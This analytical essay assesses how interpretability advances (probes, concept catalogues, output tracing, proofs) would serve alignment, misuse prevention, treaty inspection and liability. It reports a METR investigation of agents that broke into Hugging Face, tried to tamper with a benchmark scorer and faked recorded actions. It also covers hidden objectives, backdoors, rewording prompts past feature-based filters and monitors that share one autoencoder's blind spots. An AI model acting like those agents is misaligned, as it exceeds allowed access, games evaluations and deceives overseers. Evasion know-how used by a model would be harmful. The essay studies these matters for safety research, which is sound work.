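Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms of published work, and gradually agree on guidelines. The platform would also track which experiments each claim depends on. Agreed guidelines would help answer the *Daubert* question about standards. But Lan and colleagues warn that people should not trust such a system until researchers have tried and refined it, and that passing a checklist does not make a study correct.

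### Reconstructing the motives of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

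The agents had already worked out how to generate the code that counted as a correct answer to any task, so stealing answers does not explain what they did, even though many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They did not submit the code because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting it in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. A faithful account of the agents' motives therefore has to include their mistaken belief, which nobody could have discovered by studying how the test worked.

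METR relied on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning. These sources support each other. Before the break-in, most of the agents' joint activity was aimed at finding ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, which fits the motive they gave. They also wrote openly about faking evidence, and one wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts. An agent writing its reasoning to impress investigators would probably have left this out.

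But METR had only text as evidence. It did not have the agents' activations, and it could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. So it could not try the most direct test, which would be to tell new copies of the agents that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether they still aimed to study the scorer.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses. It estimates that it had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded actions, although every fake METR found was a small and obvious test. A more serious problem was that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

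These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically. METR could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

The finding about motive would probably still meet a more-likely-than-not standard, because anyone arguing for the main alternative would have to explain why the agents would steal answers they could already produce. An opposing expert would do better to challenge the reliability of the AI analysts, because nobody knows their error rate.

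The agreed scope matters more for liability. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. One of them, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour, and METR found that it had. According to its creators, about 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, which pushed agents towards cheating. This explanation is well supported, but it also reflects less badly on OpenAI than a flaw in its training would. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they followed each other's instructions, but METR could not pursue this.

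OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it computing credits that METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data than originally planned. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing removed was important to the conclusions, except in cases noted in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

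METR had itself argued for a broader investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Like the patient's expert, the investigators would need to compare versions of the model with different training, which only the developer can supply.

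## Could one advance in interpretability satisfy all four uses?

Present tools fall short in all four uses, so a fair test of the "brain scan" Amodei hopes for has to assume an advance that researchers have not yet made. Suppose they achieved one of these: a probe far more accurate than any today, a nearly complete and readable account of the concepts in a model, a faithful way to trace what caused any single output, or a mathematical proof about a network's behaviour. Each cell of the table gives what the advance would supply and then what would still be missing.

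| Advance | Alignment | Misuse | Treaty | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far more accurate probe | Alarms for known kinds of deception, but not for an objective nobody has thought of | Nearly everything, if attackers cannot adapt and the filter stays on | A quick check that reveals few secrets, but only of the model on show | A sign that something was wrong with the answer, but not the cause |
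| Nearly complete account of concepts | A list of what the model represents, but not what it aims at | A better idea of what the model knows, but not which prompts bring it out | A detailed picture of one model, which the state will not want to hand over | Possible causes to test, but not which one had an effect |
| Faithful tracing of single outputs | An explanation of bad behaviour already found, but no evidence about unseen behaviour | A faster repair of each jailbreak, but no warning of the next | An explanation of a declared model's answers, but nothing about hidden ones | Nearly everything about the answer itself, but not which training data were at fault |
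| Mathematical proof | Certainty about a precisely stated behaviour, but no precise statement of "hidden objective" | Certainty for every input covered, but no precise statement of "dangerous help" | A result a rival can check for itself, but only about one set of weights | More certainty than a court needs, at much greater cost |

### A far more accurate probe

Suppose a probe caught 99.9% of harmful requests and flagged only one harmless request in a million. In the earlier example of a service with ten million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, it would miss about one harmful request every ten days and raise about ten false alarms a day. The company could refuse every flagged request. An attacker with an independent 0.1% chance of success per attempt would need about 693 attempts for an even chance of getting through, and the failed attempts would stand out among so few false alarms.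 Such a probe would nearly meet the requirement for preventing misuse, as long as it stayed accurate against people trying to defeat it.

An equally good probe for deception would help less with alignment, because researchers need labelled examples to train it and cannot supply examples of an objective nobody has imagined. A model with a hidden objective may also tell the truth most of the time, and the probe would then correctly detect no deception.

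*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that a probe may detect information the network does not use. A misuse filter can tolerate this weakness because it only has to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. The weakness matters much more in court. A patient suing over an answer that recommended a dangerous dose still has to show what caused the answer, even if a probe flagged it.

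Treaty inspectors would like a probe because it returns a single score, so the inspected state gives away very little. But the score applies only to the model the state has chosen to show them.

### A nearly complete account of a model's concepts

If a model holds a billion concepts, as Amodei guesses even a small one might, a catalogue that correctly labelled 99.9% of them would leave a million without a correct label. A person reading one entry a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to finish the catalogue. In practice an AI system would read it, and the developer would need evidence that the system was competent and honest. In AuditBench, the AI investigator sometimes received relevant features but failed to work out what they meant.

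It would also be hard to infer a model's aims from a catalogue of its concepts. Any model trained on crime novels will have a concept of deception, so finding that concept shows little about whether the model deceives its developers. The catalogue would be more useful for judging whether a model has dangerous knowledge, because if whole groups of concepts were missing, that would suggest the model could not help much with a weapon.

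An accurate list of a model's features can still omit an important one. Researchers read these features from simpler stand-in networks, such as sparse autoencoders. Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that a stand-in can be faithful to the model and still have too few features, so that it never represents an unsafe one. If the gap between the stand-in and the model stays large however long researchers train the stand-in, the list may be too short.

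In a treaty, completeness would be a drawback, because a fuller account of a model would reveal more about the military or commercial data behind it, and the state would resist handing the account over. In a lawsuit, both sides could search the account for possible causes of the dangerous answer, but they would need another method to find out which of those causes had made a difference.

### Faithful tracing of a single output

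Liability would gain most from a tool that correctly traced any answer to its causes in the prompt and the network. The patient and the developer could stop arguing about whether the clinic's instructions affected the answer, and by how much. They might still disagree about where a faulty mechanism came from, because tracing an answer through a trained network does not show which training data produced it.

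Experts might also find more than one correct explanation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with six components and two inputs, each 0 or 1, in which the output always equals the second input. Component 1 alone reproduces the output for every input. Components 2 and 4 together also do, but neither does alone. One expert could blame component 1 and another could blame components 2 and 4, and both could show that their circuit gives the same output as the network for every input. A court could prefer the smallest circuit, but the parties would have to agree on that rule for choosing between correct explanations. Mahale's study suggests that experts would meet the same problem in real networks.

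For alignment, tracing could show whether a model that cheated on a task had misread its instructions or understood and ignored them. This helps once someone has found the cheating, but a developer clearing a model needs to know about outputs it has not yet produced. For misuse, tracing could show what several jailbreaks have in common, so engineers could repair the shared weakness instead of blocking one wording at a time. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, faster repairs reduce expected harm even if attackers find the next jailbreak just as easily.

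### A mathematical proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, so it is the only one of the four advances that directly addresses claims such as "no input defeats the safeguard". A rival government that had the weights could also check the proof on its own computers, without trusting the people who wrote it.

To prove that a model has a property, someone first has to state the property in mathematical terms. It is easy to state that a model never writes a particular string of letters, but even with a valid proof of that, an attacker could get the same information by asking for it in French. Nobody has a mathematical definition of meaningful help with a weapon, or of a hidden objective.

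The backdoor theorem also implies that, for the networks it covers, no practical method could routinely prove from the weights alone that clean networks are clean. Such a method would distinguish them from networks with a backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

Courts rarely need this much certainty. Rerunning the patient's question with and without the clinic's instructions might be enough.

### How far proofs reach today

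In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed how understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can prove how accurate one of these networks is by running it on all 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. But this quickly becomes impractical for longer inputs, because each additional number multiplies the possibilities by 64.

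The team then found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copy the one that gets the most. A mathematician who knows this can check the two steps separately instead of running the networks on every input. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
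|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are 99.9% accurate, so the shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy than the networks actually have. Gross and colleagues trace the main difficulty to small errors with no visible pattern. Suppose 100 parts of a network each differ from the explanation by up to 0.01. If the errors point in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.1 at most, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all point the same way and add up to 1. In a network with many layers, this allowance can grow until the proof guarantees nothing.

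Compact proofs have been a good way to test explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied them to small networks that had learned a type of abstract arithmetic. Previous researchers had claimed to understand such networks but had missed much of their structure. A fuller explanation gave useful guarantees for a large share of the networks, and many of those where the proof failed did not fit the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test for any causal explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found the explanation.

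Later work has handled larger networks by proving narrower claims. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in standard image-recognition networks and proved that the circuits match the full network over a continuous region around chosen images. Circuits found by the usual sampling method could stop matching after the slightest change to the input.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads in GPT-2, the model family that Mahale used. Attention heads determine which words a network draws on as it processes another word. Earlier researchers had put two of these heads in the same category. The team could guarantee that one head would keep its main focus under tiny changes to the numbers representing a sentence in all 60 test sentences, but could guarantee this for the other head in only one.

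The changes were much smaller than replacing a word. The team also tested larger changes, but these went only 3 to 7% of the way to the nearest replacement word, so a guarantee for one sentence does not extend to any other real sentence. On a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. For layers after the first, the calculation also relies on an error estimate based on samples, with a safety margin, so it is not a full proof.

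In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilt part of a GPT-2-sized network so that software could check it. The rebuilt part is a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani proved that it chooses correctly on 1,280 fixed prompts and that small disturbances to the network's final activations do not change its choice. The proof required removing a standard calculation from the network and replacing attention heads with short written programs, so it does not apply to the original model. For the very similar task of choosing the right closing bracket, the circuit was not exact until it included all 144 attention heads.

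Researchers have proved properties of language models with up to a few hundred million parameters, such as where one component directs its attention or which quotation mark comes next. Ladner and Althoff have also bounded the error of stand-ins for single layers, mainly in GPT-2 but also in a model with about a billion parameters. Their software cannot yet handle a whole language model. None of this work proves that a model is free of deception or will refuse to help with a weapon.

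### Guarantees weaker than proof

Statistical certificates work on larger models. With a certificate, an experimenter accepts a fixed chance of being wrong, such as 5%, and keeps experimenting until the evidence is strong enough. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate the minimum number of experiments as

*log(1/α) / D\**

where *α* is the accepted chance of error and *D\** is the information that an average experiment provides against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If *D\** is 0.001, a 5% chance of error requires at least about 3,000 experiments on average, and a 0.1% chance about 6,900. If *D\** is zero, no number of experiments is enough.

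He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220. For example, they certified that the circuit for recalling facts consists of exactly two attention heads in one model and exactly three in another, and they certified a claim about a mechanism for refusing requests. These are the largest models with any such guarantee in this line of work. But each certificate covers only a claim that somebody wrote down in advance. A circuit also counts as sufficient if it succeeds often enough across the tested prompts, so it could still fail on a single exceptional prompt, which matters a great deal for misuse.

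Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, are trying to estimate how often a network behaves in a given way without running it on examples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate the distribution of activations at each layer and use it to estimate the average output. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method's squared error was sometimes less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computing. Its advantage was greater for rarer events.

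Estimating from a model's weights how often it will behave badly could eventually help with alignment. If one conversation in a million triggers bad behaviour, a developer needs about three million random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An estimate from the weights would not require finding the trigger. So far, though, the method works only on untrained networks with random weights, and on inputs that follow a simple formula. Even a perfected version would help less with misuse, because an attacker looks for the rare input on purpose.

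### Why progress might carry over

The four uses need many of the same things, including the weights, saved copies of earlier versions, records of activations, sparse autoencoders and people who can use them. A developer that has paid for these to look for deception can use them again to build a misuse filter or investigate an accident. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that interpretability could serve auditors, certifiers, insurers and corporate buyers in this way. It suggests building models from separate, traceable parts and keeping unalterable records of which parts produced each decision. An auditor might use the records to check for discrimination, and an insurer might examine how easily a safety mechanism could fail.

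One finding can also serve several purposes. Seth and Sankarapu describe a "refusal cliff" that other researchers found by probing some models that reason before answering. In these models, the internal signal for refusing a harmful request drops sharply partway through the reasoning. A developer could use this finding to strengthen the model's refusals, and an investigator could use it to explain why a model answered a particular harmful request.

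Partial improvements would also help. In the earlier example where one model in ten has a hidden objective, raising the detection rate from 50% to 75% would cut the chance that a model with a clean result has one from 5.3% to 2.7%. If the improvement came from recording activations more accurately, it might also reduce a misuse filter's false alarms and give an expert witness a lower error rate to report in court.

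Access to a model's internals is the strongest example of something all four uses share. Two small networks described by He and colleagues give identical outputs in the tests considered but are organised differently inside. No number of those tests could tell the networks apart, but recording one internal component distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Seth and Sankarapu point out that outsiders rarely have such access. A secure way of providing it might therefore help several uses at once, even if interpretability itself did not advance.

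### Why success in one use may not carry over

Researchers validate a tool against particular opponents. An auditor who reads a model's features to check alignment normally chooses the prompts, so nobody is rewording them to fool the tool, whereas a misuse filter has to work against people who reword their prompts to get past it.

Ladner and Althoff tested how much difference this could make. In their example, a request about growing a pathogen activates pathogen-related features, so an auditor reading those features would refuse it. After a small rewording, the strongest features relate to workplace culture, and the auditor would allow the request. Across five families of open models, they replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. On average, the two sets shared the equivalent of about 11 to 18 features, depending on the model and the stand-in.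 When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the sets shared the equivalent of about 5 to 14.

Some of the change may be real, because rewording can also change the model's response. GPT-2's next word changed after 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff then trained a stand-in to match GPT-2 under such changes, which reduced the guaranteed limit on the stand-in's error by about 90%. They could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features. An auditor who used feature readings to screen dangerous requests would therefore need to test the readings on reworded requests, even if they had worked well in alignment audits.

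Results may not even carry over to another version of the same model. In five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in the random numbers used in training, He and colleagues found that, by their stricter standard, some needed two attention heads to carry the answer in a simple language task and others needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A developer who validated a circuit on one version would have to check it again after further training, even if the model's answers looked the same.

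Incomplete access is a particular problem for treaty inspectors. In a four-component network, He and colleagues left one component unrecorded and tried to measure how strongly the network worked as a single whole. However much data they collected, any valid 95% range for the answer had to span, on average, at least 84% of the largest possible value. Changing the unrecorded component directly can remove this kind of uncertainty, but a state with something to hide could refuse permission. A developer can make such changes to its own model, so its success would not show that treaty inspectors could do the same.

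The uses also conflict over how much about the tool can be disclosed. A court will want to know how a probe works, what examples it was trained on and how often it fails. An attacker with the same information could test reworded prompts on a private copy without risking an account ban. Treaty inspectors would keep their questions secret for similar reasons. A company could publish one probe and keep another secret, but the public probe's error rate might not apply to the secret one.

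### When people rely on the wrong result, or on one tool

Because the same words describe each use, people can apply a result to the wrong one without noticing. A company might test its deception probe on models that researchers had instructed to lie, and report that the probe is "95% accurate". A regulator might take this as evidence that a new model has no hidden objective, and a lawyer might present it as a 95% chance that the model lied to one patient. The original experiment supports neither conclusion. Sengupta and colleagues use the term "explanation theater" for compelling explanations that fail under scrutiny, and warn that such explanations could give auditors false confidence in a model's safety. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial understanding as one risk of interpretability.

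A good tool creates a different danger if everyone relies on it. Suppose any tool has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the four uses rely on four tools whose flaws are independent, the chance that all four fail together is one in 10,000. If they share one tool and the flaw affects every use, that chance is 10%. Sharing a tool makes the uses more likely to fail together, although the average number of failures is 0.4 in both cases.

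This is worse when one use is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Imagine that a developer's sparse autoencoder has no feature for a certain kind of sabotage. The developer checks the model with it before release and finds nothing. After release, a monitor based on the same autoencoder misses the sabotage. After an accident, investigators examine the same features and blame the operator's instructions. Because all three checks rely on the same autoencoder, their agreement amounts to only one piece of evidence. AAL-4 audits call for several teams with different tools partly to avoid this.

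An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared tool can exploit it wherever the tool is used. If one group of engineers trains a model to produce good readings on it, those readings become weaker evidence for everyone else who uses the tool.

### What this means for the argument from opacity

Amodei argues that many AI risks are consequences of opacity. Even if he is right, an advance that makes models more transparent would not necessarily reduce all of those risks.

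Opacity is only one cause of each risk, and its share varies. Suppose, with invented figures, that it accounts for 80% of the danger from deceptive models, 40% of the danger from misuse and 10% of the danger that a state will cheat on a treaty. An advance that halved opacity's effect would reduce these dangers by 40%, 20% and 5%. A state could still use hidden chips to cheat on a treaty even if every declared model were fully transparent.

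A real advance in interpretability would help some of the four uses more than others. Opacity covers many unanswered questions about a network, such as what it knows, what it would do if someone tricked it, what it aims at and why it gave a particular answer. Researchers can answer one of these and learn little about the others. An accurate probe would greatly improve misuse filters but might miss an unfamiliar hidden objective, while tracing how a model produced a single output would help courts much more than treaty inspectors.

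Progress in interpretability could reduce one risk while increasing another. A developer that finds the mechanism a model uses to refuse harmful requests can monitor and protect it. If the model's weights are public, someone else could use the same finding to disable that mechanism. Barez and colleagues include malicious exploitation among the field's risks.

A defender of Amodei can reply that he never claimed interpretability would reduce all the risks equally. He wrote that the risks would be "much easier to address" if models were interpretable. He also called the race between interpretability and AI progress "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves people's ability to diagnose problems. Both statements allow for large differences between uses. The poor results for treaties also weaken an extension of his argument more than the argument itself.

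The defender can also object to testing the advances one at a time, because in practice they would support each other. A developer could use a catalogue of concepts to find signs that a model has a certain objective, use tracing to test whether the objective affects the model's answers, and train a probe on those cases to detect the objective while the model is in use. Together the advances would fill many of the gaps in the table for alignment, misuse and liability. A developer who completely understood a model could answer any question about it that they could state clearly enough.

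This is a good reply, but it depends on the tools becoming nearly complete, and Amodei urges haste because very powerful AI may arrive before that happens. Until then, some tools will work well and others will not, and each will reduce some risks more than others. A company that reports better interpretability should say which risk it has reduced and by how much, because progress against one risk is only weak evidence of progress against the rest.
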